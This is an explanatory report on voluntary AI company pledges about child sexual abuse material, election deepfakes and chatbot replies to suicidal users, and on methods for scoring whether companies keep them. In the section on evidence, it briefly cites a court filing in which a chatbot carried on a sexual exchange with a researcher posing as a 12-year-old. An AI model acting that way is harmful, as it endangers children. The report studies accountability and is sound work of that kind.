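# Voluntary AI safety pledges on child safety, elections and self-harm, and how to judge whether companies keep them

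## What companies have promised on child safety, elections and self-harm

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a company's public promise to do something that no law required at the time. AI developers and the platforms where people post AI-generated content have made many such pledges since 2023. Some cover the safety of AI models in general, while others address one kind of harm, such as sexual abuse images of children, the deception of voters, or harmful chatbot replies to people who are thinking about suicide.

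A pledge takes one of three forms. An accord is a single text that many companies sign, usually because a nonprofit or a conference brought them together. A government-brokered pledge is one that officials negotiate and then announce, naming the companies that agreed to it. A company can also make a promise alone about its own product, in a blog post or a statement to reporters.

The White House has brokered several voluntary AI safety pledges. In 2023 it collected general commitments on testing, security and labelling from fifteen companies, which the law firm Akin Gump listed in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers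 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described this as the United States sticking with self-regulation. "Morally binding" is an accurate label, because a president's presence adds publicity and perhaps some pressure but does not make a promise legally binding.

Acting alone, OpenAI promised on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would have new guardrails for teenagers and people in emotional distress by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

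An accord signed by twenty companies can include only wording that all twenty accept, so accords tend to use general verbs. A company making its own pledge can name its product and sometimes a date, but it can also rewrite the pledge later without asking anyone.

### Child safety

The main text on child safety is a set of principles called Safety by Design. Two American organisations convened the effort: Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for finding child abuse images, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology. They told the US standards agency NIST in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content* that they had run a working group with AI companies since July 2023.

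The group published its definitions and principles in Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. AI-generated CSAM ranges from wholly synthetic images to real photographs with generated elements added. A broader term, child sexual exploitation material, also covers grooming messages, sexual extortion and advertisements for CSAM. This term matters because a text chatbot that writes a grooming script has not produced CSAM under these definitions.

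Thorn's launch announcement of 23 April 2024 named nine signatories: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Thorn, 2024). An updated text from July lists eleven, including Amazon as an April signatory and Invoke, which joined in July (Thorn, 2024). Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm, promised only to support its clients in meeting the principles.

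There are nine principles, three for each stage in the life of a model.

- **Develop.** Signatories promise to keep CSAM and exploitation material out of their training data and to report any confirmed CSAM to the authorities. They promise to stress-test models for the ability to produce such material. They also promise to work on provenance, meaning ways to tell where a picture came from.
- **Deploy.** They promise to combat abusive content and conduct in their products and to give users a way to report it. They promise to assess their own models before hosting them and to minimise the hosting of other people's models that generate abuse images. They also promise to encourage outside developers to take responsibility for safety, for instance by adding a child safety section to a model's documentation.
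- **Maintain.** They promise to remove from their platforms and search results the models and "nudify" services that people use to make this material. They promise to invest in research, and to keep detecting and removing CSAM on their own services.

A model trained without any abuse images can still make one if its training data includes both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography, because it can combine the two. The principles therefore call for companies to address that mixture as well as delete illegal files.

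A provenance signal, a term that comes up again with elections, is a watermark or attached metadata showing that someone used AI to make or alter a picture, video or recording. A watermark is part of the content itself, visibly or invisibly, while metadata travels with the file. In child protection, these signals are meant to help police who search through abuse images for a child in danger tell which pictures show a real child.

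In April 2024, signatories also agreed to release progress updates as they acted on the principles, and the July text commits them to publishing and sharing documentation of their progress. Neither version sets a date, a format or a list of figures to report. Stability AI set its own schedule in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, which promises transparency reports "annually as of 2025". Thorn called its October 2025 summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), the first annual progress update.

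Much of the remaining wording is loose. The companies committed to the principles, but the paper's mitigations for carrying them out are optional, so a signatory can accept the duty to stress-test without accepting any particular test. Companies commit to "considering" watermarks "as technically feasible" under the provenance principle, and to "endeavor" to provide information under the one on documentation. No principle sets how many abusive outputs, or how many abusive models on a hosting site, would count as a failure. Some of the vagueness has a legal cause. Signatories promised stress tests only "within the bounds of law", and a company cannot freely generate illegal images to count them.

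The working group also deliberately wrote nothing for app stores, domain registrars or the firms that rent out the chips on which people train models, because it wanted to start with the companies it thought could do most. Amazon and Google both signed, but the principles don't cover their chip rental businesses.

Other absences are harder to interpret, because the lists do not show whether a company refused to sign or was never invited. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and Inflection, a chatbot developer, helped to write the paper but do not appear among the signatories. The image generator Midjourney, Elon Musk's xAI and the companion-chatbot company Character.AI are also missing.

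The principles have since informed more detailed guidance for developers. In September 2025, a working group at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, voted to send a draft recommended practice to ballot. That December, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute. Neither document adds signatories to the 2024 pledge.

The second child safety text is a set of three commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which the White House (2024) announced on 12 September 2024. Image-based sexual abuse includes CSAM and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent.

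| Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|
| Source training datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Use feedback loops and repeated stress-testing so that models do not output such abuse | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Take nude images out of training data, but only "when appropriate" and subject to what the model is for | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |

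The commitments on sourcing and stress-testing repeat Safety by Design almost word for word and extend it to adult victims. The commitment on nude images is new and is the easiest to avoid, because the company decides what is appropriate and what its model is for. A developer that kept every nude image in its data could still argue that it had complied.

Common Crawl, which ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* described as a repository of data trawled from the open internet, joined only the commitment on sourcing. An archive would not be expected to promise to stress-test models. But Common Crawl supplies training data, so its absence from the promise to remove nude images from that data is harder to explain, and the White House gave no reason for it.

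Google and Meta made none of the three commitments. The White House instead credited them with steps of their own, such as Google's July changes to its search engine and Meta's removal of around 63,000 Instagram accounts that had attempted financial sextortion. Both companies had already made promises about training data by signing Safety by Design.

### Elections

Technology companies made the election pledge on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. More than 50 countries were due to hold national elections that year. A month earlier, robocalls had used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary.

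The pledge covers AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The conference lists eight commitments in *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Signatories agreed to:

1. develop and use technology that reduces the risks from such content, including open-source tools where appropriate;
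2. assess the models within the accord's scope for those risks;
3. seek to detect the content on their platforms;
4. seek to "appropriately address" what they detect;
5. foster resilience to it across the industry;
6. be open with the public about how they deal with it;
7. keep engaging with civil society organisations and academics;
8. support public awareness and media literacy.

None of the accord's eight commitments requires a company to take a deepfake down. The Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Swenson (2024) pointed this out the day it was signed, in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, and called the accord "largely symbolic". Companies promised "reasonable precautions" and "swift and proportionate responses" but didn't define these terms. Two of the commitments begin with "seeking to", so they only require a company to try.

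The pledge covers only sound and pictures, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date in text. It also excludes "cheapfakes", deceptive edits made without AI, although the signatories acknowledged that these can serve the same purpose. Its title ties it to the 2024 elections.

The accord began with 20 signatories. Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced it, and twelve others signed the same day, including Anthropic, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, Stability AI and X. The conference now lists 27, but three of those are Microsoft and its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn, which signed separately. The list also includes a chip designer (Arm) and two security software firms (McAfee and Trend Micro). A promise to detect deepfakes "on their platforms" requires far more of TikTok than of Arm, so fewer than 27 companies took on all eight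 duties.

X's signature surprised observers because Musk had sharply cut its content moderation teams. Midjourney did not sign and did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment. The Munich Security Conference took on coordinating the signatories and hosting discussions, including a February 2025 roundtable with 25 representatives of technology companies, policymakers, academia and civil society. It did not list checking on the signatories among its tasks.

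### Self-harm

Self-harm looks different, because here most promises come from one company and concern one product. Three measures recur.

The oldest of these measures is the crisis-line referral. When a user types something that suggests suicidal thinking, the product shows the number of a helpline, such as 988 in the United States. Search engines have done this for more than a decade. A parental alert notifies a linked parent when software flags a teenager's conversation as a sign of risk. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026) reported that Meta announced one for its chatbot in July 2026, following OpenAI. Age prediction software estimates a user's age from what the person types and flags some accounts for further verification. Companies turned to it because teenagers have little reason to enter their real age or connect a parent's account. Anthropic's rule is simpler in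 principle, since it admits only users who enter a birthday that makes them over 18.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), written for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, compared six developers' public policies on suicide and self-harm as of February 2026. Anthropic runs a classifier that triggers a banner with crisis resources. Google's Gemini redirects high-risk prompts to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT combines empathy and hotline details with "grounding" exercises, which calm people by turning their attention to their surroundings. Meta offers outside developers an optional filter for its Llama models. xAI prohibits the promotion of self-harm in its acceptable use policy. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no public policy on the subject.

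Not all of these measures are pledges. An acceptable use policy mostly tells customers what they may not do, and an optional filter leaves someone else to decide whether to use it. Even the clear promises leave open what counts as a good response. Saltz and Leibowicz found no industry agreement on how to identify suicidal thinking, how to reply appropriately, or when to bring in a human. They also argue that cutting off a conversation with a person in crisis may itself do harm. Google and OpenAI could therefore both keep their promises while responding to the same user in nearly opposite ways.

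Joint schemes exist, but they mostly concern what people post. In September 2024 Meta, Snap and TikTok became the founding members of Thrive, which the nonprofit Mental Health Coalition set up with Meta's help. Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, explained how it works in *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online* (2024). When a company finds an image or video that breaks its rules, it computes a hash, a numerical code that corresponds to the file, and shares the code with the other members, which can then look for the same file on their own services. The scheme started with graphic images of suicide and self-harm and viral challenges that encourage either. The shared signals carry no information that identifies an account.

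Thrive does not cover chatbots, because a reply that a model writes for one user is not a file in circulation. It also does not specify what a member must do with a match. Davis wrote that other companies "can investigate and take action", which allows them to act but does not require it.

The same coalition launched a second scheme, Safe Online Standards, on 10 February 2026. Companies voluntarily submit documents about their policies and features, and a panel of outside experts rates how well they protect users aged 13 to 19. The Mental Health Coalition's *First-Ever Standards and Ratings To Protect Teen Mental Health Online* (2026) names Discord, Google and YouTube, Meta, TikTok, Pinterest, Roblox and Twitch as the first group, with Snap due to apply during the year. These companies have agreed to be rated, but the scheme doesn't commit them to any particular safeguard.

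The best of the three ratings, "use carefully", is not demanding. It describes platforms whose filters "help reduce exposure" to harmful material, according to Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system*. The coalition says it developed the standards without money or influence from technology companies. Engadget also reported that the coalition's partnerships with Meta date back to its early days in 2020, which does not necessarily contradict that claim.

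The nearest thing to a joint effort on chatbots in early 2026 was a workshop that Partnership on AI held in March at OpenAI's New York offices. More than 50 people attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Saltz and Leibowicz concluded afterwards that shared definitions, common benchmarks and trusted venues for exchanging information "do not yet exist". Outside groups have started to draft some of these. Crisis Text Line, a counselling service, is helping to write standards for AI products, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards*. Companies are not bound by a nonprofit's standards unless they adopt them.

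### Why companies sign

Companies mostly say they signed because the problems require cooperation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that no company, government or civil society organisation could handle election deepfakes alone. Davis said of Thrive that self-harm content moves between platforms, so the platforms have to share what they find. Google's Laurie Richardson said that the child safety principles complement the company's existing work, which suggests that Google did not expect to change much. OpenAI's head of youth well-being, Lauren Jonas, told Semafor that the aim was "to avoid the mistakes that were made before us", meaning those of social media.

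The need for cooperation is a good reason to have an accord, but it does not explain why the wording is so soft. Clegg said that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that nobody wanted a straitjacket. O'Brien and Swenson gave a similar but less flattering explanation, that vague terms and the lack of binding requirements probably helped win over such a varied group. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave the companies some credit because they have their own interest in keeping their tools from being used to interfere in elections, but she noted that the accord was voluntary and said she would be watching for follow-through.

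Critics also point to the timing of these promises. OpenAI made its September 2025 promise a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. The platforms that agreed to the Safe Online Standards ratings did so amid pressure from lawmakers and what KFF Health News' *Meta, TikTok, And Snap Agree To Teen Safety Ratings* called "a slew of lawsuits". This timing doesn't prove a motive, since a lawsuit may alert a company to a real defect as well as create legal risk. The platforms also have a commercial reason to take part, because the Mental Health Coalition pitches its ratings to advertisers as a guide to where to spend.

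Ryan McBain, a RAND researcher who studies chatbots and suicide, called the 2025 promises from OpenAI and Meta encouraging but "incremental". Without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, he told the Associated Press, "we're still relying on companies to self-regulate" (carried in Claims Journal, 2025). By November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation was arguing in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that a legal duty of care to users should replace chatbot companies' voluntary commitments.

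## Turning a pledge into items that can be checked

Each of the nine principles in the Safety by Design pledge contains several promises, and a company may keep some and neglect others, so assessors can't mark the whole pledge as simply kept or broken. They first have to split the text into items, each worded so that evidence can show whether the company has done it.

Political scientists have long broken government pledges into items that can be checked. A research group at the University of Toronto has scored G7 members on their summit promises every year since 1996, and the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) gives the rules. The word "and" usually divides a sentence into two items, unless the halves are nearly the same in substance. A sentence with "or" stays whole because a government can satisfy it by doing either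 thing. A list after "including" may only illustrate a single promise. Under these rules, a pledge to cut dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources counts as two items with one shared goal.

The assessor should then write down what evidence would count for each item before looking at any company, because anyone who reads the companies' reports first will be tempted to accept whatever evidence they contain. The assessor should also decide at this stage how to treat hedges. For example, Meta (2024) adopted the Safety by Design principles "to be applied as appropriate", which could excuse almost anything. A reasonable rule is that Meta may rely on that phrase only where it names the principle it judged inappropriate and explains why.

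### The training data principle, item by item

The first Safety by Design principle covers training data and can be split into at least four items to check. The table shows one possible set of evidence, drawn partly from the optional measures in the same paper by Thorn and its partners.

| Item and wording | In place if | Working if | Does not apply to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid risky sources: "avoid or mitigate training data with a known risk" | The company says which kinds of source it excludes, or how it cleans risky ones | A comparison with lists of known abuse sites finds none in the dataset, or shows that the cleaning worked | Companies that train no models |
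| Screen the data: "detect and remove CSAM and CSEM" (exploitation material) | The company describes its screening tools and runs them before training | In a controlled test, the tools catch most abusive files and few innocent ones | Companies that train no models |
| Report: "report any confirmed CSAM to the relevant authorities" | The company has a reporting channel and uses it | The authorities can act on what they receive | Companies that screened properly and found nothing |
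| Deal with the mixture of "depictions of children alongside adult sexual content" | The company describes how it separates the two, or what else it does about the risk | Samples of the data show the separation, or lawful tests show that the model cannot combine the two | Developers of text-only models |

The screening item could be split into one for CSAM and one for exploitation material, because they require different tools and a company could screen well for one and not at all for the other. Software can find known abuse images by comparing hashes, but that method will not find a grooming script that nobody has catalogued. Each item should cover both detection and removal, since finding a file achieves nothing if it stays in the dataset.

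The first item remains a single item because its wording is "avoid or mitigate", so a company that uses a risky source but cleans it has kept its promise. This reading is generous and makes the item overlap with screening, but it follows the wording the companies signed.

Thorn notes that US federal law already requires developers to report CSAM if they count as electronic communication or remote computing services. Since these companies must report what they find, their reporting is little evidence of whether they keep voluntary promises. The assessor can record it but should leave it out of the score.

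The mixture item is the hardest to judge. Thorn suggests making "best efforts" to keep children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, but only for open-source models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The principle itself isn't limited to open-source models, so a company that keeps its weights private has promised to address the risk without any agreed way of doing so. Marking that company "does not apply" would be wrong, so the assessor has to decide what would be enough and say so openly.

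### Existing, working and lasting

An item needs more than one finding, because a measure can exist without being effective, and an effective measure can be dropped the following year.

Amazon's screening of training data shows the difference. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) wrote that it scans public web data for known CSAM before training, then removes and reports what it finds. By Amazon's account, it has the screening and reporting measures in place. In 2025 the scan flagged 1,098,047 items, and Amazon reported all of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them.

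Engineers judge a detection tool by its precision, the share of flagged items that are what the tool is meant to find, and its recall, the share of all such items that it flags. Amazon's precision was 0.4%, but its letter includes no figure for recall. Recall matters more for screening, because a missed abuse image stays in the data, while a false alarm only removes a harmless file.

The false alarms mattered a great deal for the reporting item, because Amazon was filing reports but the reporting wasn't working. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reported that a child safety organisation called the reports "inactionable", and Amazon said at the time that it could not give further details of where the material came from. Amazon has since retracted the false reports, given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed files where it had them, and added filters.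 The episode is also relevant to the item about risky sources. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, said the volume raised questions about "where the data is coming from", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

To find out whether a measure lasts, the assessor has to repeat the same check later. A good time to recheck training data is when the developer releases its next major model, because it will probably have collected new data. It also helps to save dated copies of company web pages, since companies often take old documents down.

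Outcome, the change in actual harm, is a separate question. According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024. In 2025 NCMEC received more than a million. Most of the increase came from one company's error-prone scan, so the counts don't show that AI-related abuse grew about fifteenfold. Even an accurate scan would raise the count, so a company that keeps its promise to search harder can make the figures look worse.

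The Global Governance Program likewise separates compliance from impact. It does not require strict proof that a promise caused the action that fulfilled it. The same rule makes sense for companies, because outsiders can rarely tell what a company would have done without the pledge.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete published example of this method for AI pledges. It scores the fifteen companies that made the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024.

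The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase from the original text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total. For each score, they searched the company's own blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, press coverage and outside analysis. They also excluded anything published after 31 December 2024, so the results cannot show whether a measure lasted.

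Two of the four authors scored each pair independently, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest together. Two people tossing coins would agree on a yes-or-no question about half the time, so this rate is decent but not impressive. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. They published their criteria and their reason for every score, so anyone can recalculate the results under different rules.

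The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four indicators). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

### What a one and a zero mean

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that they found it had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them if it did not disclose what it had done.

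A score of one means that the researchers found a company document that met their criterion and accepted its account as true. They did not test whether any of the measures worked. They did reject some claims. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but got no point because it did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

On child safety, the White House text contains only the words "protect children", in a list of things that companies "commit generally" to doing. To turn this into an indicator, Wang and colleagues decided that a company should work with organisations such as Thorn and NCMEC against CSAM, and should design services and release tools that reduce the risk of misuse. Paying for outside research was not enough.

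Eleven companies received the point: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce and Stability AI. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Scale AI did not, because the researchers found no relevant evidence for any of them.

Nine of the eleven points were given for a partnership or a seat on a task force. The other two were given for specific practices: Adobe matches files against databases of known abuse material, and Anthropic reports CSAM to NCMEC. The evidence for Microsoft's point is its announcement that it had joined Safety by Design, which is another promise. Cohere had also promised the White House in September 2024 to safeguard its training data from sexual abuse images, and it scored zero. The source for Salesforce's point dates from 2019, four years before the company made the pledge.

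Meta got its point even though, as the researchers note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. That rule is consistent, but it means the result shows only that eleven of the sixteen companies had something relevant to point to, not that those eleven protect children.

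The Toronto researchers score a lack of evidence as −1 on a three-point scale, which *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* explains as +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for non-compliance. When they convert the scale to percentages, −1 becomes 0%, so the practical effect is the same as a zero from Wang and colleagues, though −1 looks harsher. More usefully, they require the analyst to list every source searched, so a reader can judge whether "no evidence" followed a serious search.

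### How weighting changes a score

A developer might avoid risky sources, screen for CSAM and report what it finds, but do nothing about exploitation material or data that mixes depictions of children with adult content. Its score on the training data principle would depend on how the assessor counts these items.

| Way of counting | Items done | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four items of equal weight, with CSAM screening enough for the second | 3 of 4 | 75% |
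| Screening split into CSAM and exploitation material | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Four items, with the mixture counting double | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Four items, minus reporting because the law requires it | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The developer's conduct is the same in every row. Splitting a promise into two items doubles its weight.

The White House scores show the same effect. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators, while the one on rewarding outsiders who find flaws has two. If every indicator counts equally, the average company scores 53%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. If every commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49% and Google to 72%, while Microsoft rises to 74%. Neither method is wrong, so the scores can't establish which of the two companies keeps its commitments better.

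Treating "or" as "and" can also lower a company's score. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these as two indicators. Five companies, including Google and Meta, did one of the two and got 50%, although the pledge required only one. Inflection, which had no existing bounty programme, lost a point for not including AI systems in one. Under the Toronto rule, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

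Items that cannot apply to a company also complicate scoring. Wang and colleagues usually gave such items a one by default. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, and seven of its 14 points were defaults: three for the security of model weights and four for labelling AI-made audio and pictures. Its score is 47% with those seven items included and 30% (seven of 23) with them left out.

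This choice also explains why the paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The higher figure includes Palantir's three default points, and the lower one counts them as zeros. The same rule inflates the average for the highest-scoring commitment, provenance, to 92%. Half of the companies had no audio or image models to label and received full marks by default, while the other eight averaged 84%. Leaving inapplicable items out of both the points earned and the points possible, and stating how many were left out, would avoid these problems.

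An assessor may also want weak promises to count for less. The Toronto manual gives an example from the 2025 G7 summit, where members' interim compliance with 20 priority promises averaged 75%. Twelve promises committed members to do more than before, and compliance with those averaged 78%. The other eight committed them to little new, and halving their scores lowers the overall average to 61%. The manual then compares the 78% with 35% for the weak promises, as if members had mostly ignored them, but 35% is the halved score. The actual rate must have been about 70%. Anyone who adjusts scores this way should publish the unadjusted ones as well.

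### Vague verbs

Promises to "support", "encourage" or "promote" something can be hard to score. The Toronto manual treats them as commitments only in some cases, depending on what follows the verb. A promise to support an institution's work counts, because a government can act on it, but a promise to support the institution's principles does not. By that test, the Safety by Design promise to "support the developer ecosystem in their efforts to address child safety risks" probably counts, but only just.

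An assessor who keeps such an item has to fill in what the company left out. For the White House promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed partly because its documents did not mention a trust and safety team, although it had set up a Safety and Security Committee.

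The researchers were much stricter about the promise to help citizens understand AI. They required a sustained programme covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point because the fund's description covered only capabilities. All 16 companies scored zero. The promise to "protect children" is also loosely worded, yet a partnership was enough to meet it. Scores on vague items therefore reflect the assessor's strictness as much as the companies' behaviour, so it would be sensible to report them separately from scores on precise items.

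### Does yes-or-no scoring reward paperwork?

One objection to this method is that a company can raise its score by writing a web page, and the published scores partly support that objection. Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming (stress-testing) exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it did not say which risks they covered. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

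Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no indicators can be reductive, but argue that narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement. They also argue that relying on companies' own disclosures is fair because each company controls what it publishes. But this also gives companies control over their scores, which is what the critics object to.

A finer scale would not solve the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades each criterion from 0 to 100%, with 10% for a bare mention and 50% for decent information, and scores "we may consider" lower than a firm commitment. This separates a full account from a passing remark, but the grade still depends on a document and measures how strong a promise is, not whether the company kept it.

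The complaint is about how people interpret the score. Company documents are reasonable evidence that a measure is in place but poor evidence that it works. Without them, outsiders would often not know what to test. If an assessor records "in place" and "working" in separate columns, and leaves the second blank until someone has run a test, a company can earn only the first mark through documents alone.

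Companies and governments could write pledges that are easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role, so that nobody scores a firm on protecting models it does not build. Finally, they recommend that signatories publish what they have done about each commitment, for instance in a report six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its commitments to its actions. The researchers praised the format but stressed that the page did not prove Anthropic had met its commitments.

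## Choosing the evidence: who can verify a pledge, and with what access

Finding out whether a company's safeguards work usually takes someone outside the company, and what that person can learn depends on their access. A journalist with an ordinary account can see a chatbot's replies, a regulator can demand to know how many people moderate it, and an auditor may be able to read the internal records.

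The main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest, are self-reports, self-reports collected by a third party, product tests, leaked or court-disclosed documents, answers compelled by a regulator, and independent audits. The best evidence still depends on what is being checked. For example, a tester with a phone can see whether a helpline number appears, which an auditor who reads policies may never find out.

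### What each kind can show

Self-reports are free to outsiders, and for some items, such as the screening of training data, they are often the only evidence. But the company chooses the subject, the period and the figures, so self-reports tend to omit unflattering facts. Even an honest self-report can mislead. Amazon counted a million reports to NCMEC, and reviewers later found that nearly all were false alarms.

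A third party that collects self-reports can ask every company the same questions, so readers can compare the answers and see which ones a company didn't answer. Thorn gathers progress updates on Safety by Design, and the Mental Health Coalition's panel rates platforms on the documents they submit. This takes a small staff and no legal powers. But the collector has to take most answers on trust, and it can't push very hard because companies are free to stop taking part.

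Product tests need no permission from the company. The tester needs accounts, time and, for self-harm, clinicians who can judge the replies. The result covers only the prompts, accounts and model version tested, so it can't show how often real users encounter the same failure. A company can also fix the published examples without fixing the underlying fault. For child sexual abuse images, the law rules out the most direct test, which is trying to generate them.

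Leaked and court-disclosed documents can show what staff knew and what managers decided, which companies don't volunteer. According to Duball, the New York Times used company emails in September 2026 to report that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. But whoever leaks or sues chooses the documents, so the documents can prove that something happened without showing how common it was. They also tend to surface after the harm, and the leaker may lose their job.

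Not everything in a court file is a company record. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a public filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy that contains a chatbot's sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. An assessor should treat that exchange as a product test, even though it appears in a court file.

A regulator with legal powers can ask about things a company would rather leave out, and can punish it for not answering. This takes a law, specialist staff and sometimes years in court. The answers are still the company's own account, though given under threat of a penalty.

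An independent auditor can compare that account with records and systems. Audits are expensive, and they are much less useful if the company chooses what the auditor examines or keeps the findings private. An auditor can also do little to verify a promise so vague that no record could contradict it.

### The EU disinformation code

The most developed scheme for collecting self-reports is the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. It began in 2018 as a voluntary text, and a stronger version took effect in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. It had 40 signatories in January 2025, including platforms, advertising firms and fact-checkers, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The code is much broader than the Munich election accord, but it includes measures on deepfakes, provenance signals and political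 advertising.

Signatories choose which measures to accept, then report on them in a common format. They describe what they did in "qualitative reporting elements" and give numbers in "service level indicators". For media literacy, for example, a platform has to report how many times people saw its literacy tool and how they used it. Major platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year, according to the European Commission.

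The reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied to platforms for data under EU law and how many the platforms had refused. Audits and risk assessments did not include these figures, so outsiders can sometimes learn more from a good questionnaire than from an audit.

Reviewers still found the reports poor. Democracy Reporting International cites a 2024 study by Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park, which found partial compliance and significant gaps in both the descriptions and the numbers. It also cites the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which concluded in December 2024 that most platforms had not shown that they were carrying out their fact-checking commitments effectively. The network's members have a stake in those commitments because many fact-checkers depend on platform money.

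The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which brings together researchers and fact-checkers, evaluated the first half of 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Most major platforms were struggling to meet their fact-checking obligations, according to Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code*.

In October 2024 the signatories asked for the code to become part of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The largest platforms would then face a yearly independent audit of the commitments they had accepted. In January 2025 the Commission published the platforms' updated lists of measures, which were much shorter than before. The table adds up Democracy Reporting International's counts for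 each company's services.

| Company and services | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Bing, LinkedIn, advertising) | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (Search, YouTube, advertising) | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger) | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All eleven services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

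X dropped out, and Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* names it as the notable absence from the converted code among the major platforms.

Several of the cuts concern verification. Every platform dropped the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers who want data. Microsoft's advertising business withdrew from a measure allowing third-party audits of its reports and from yearly reporting on the code's indicators. Bing dropped measures on working with other services against malicious deepfakes and on reporting its policies against AI-generated manipulation. Microsoft had signed the Munich accord less than a year earlier, and the Commission had opened an enforcement process against Bing in 2024 over deepfakes and other risks to voters.

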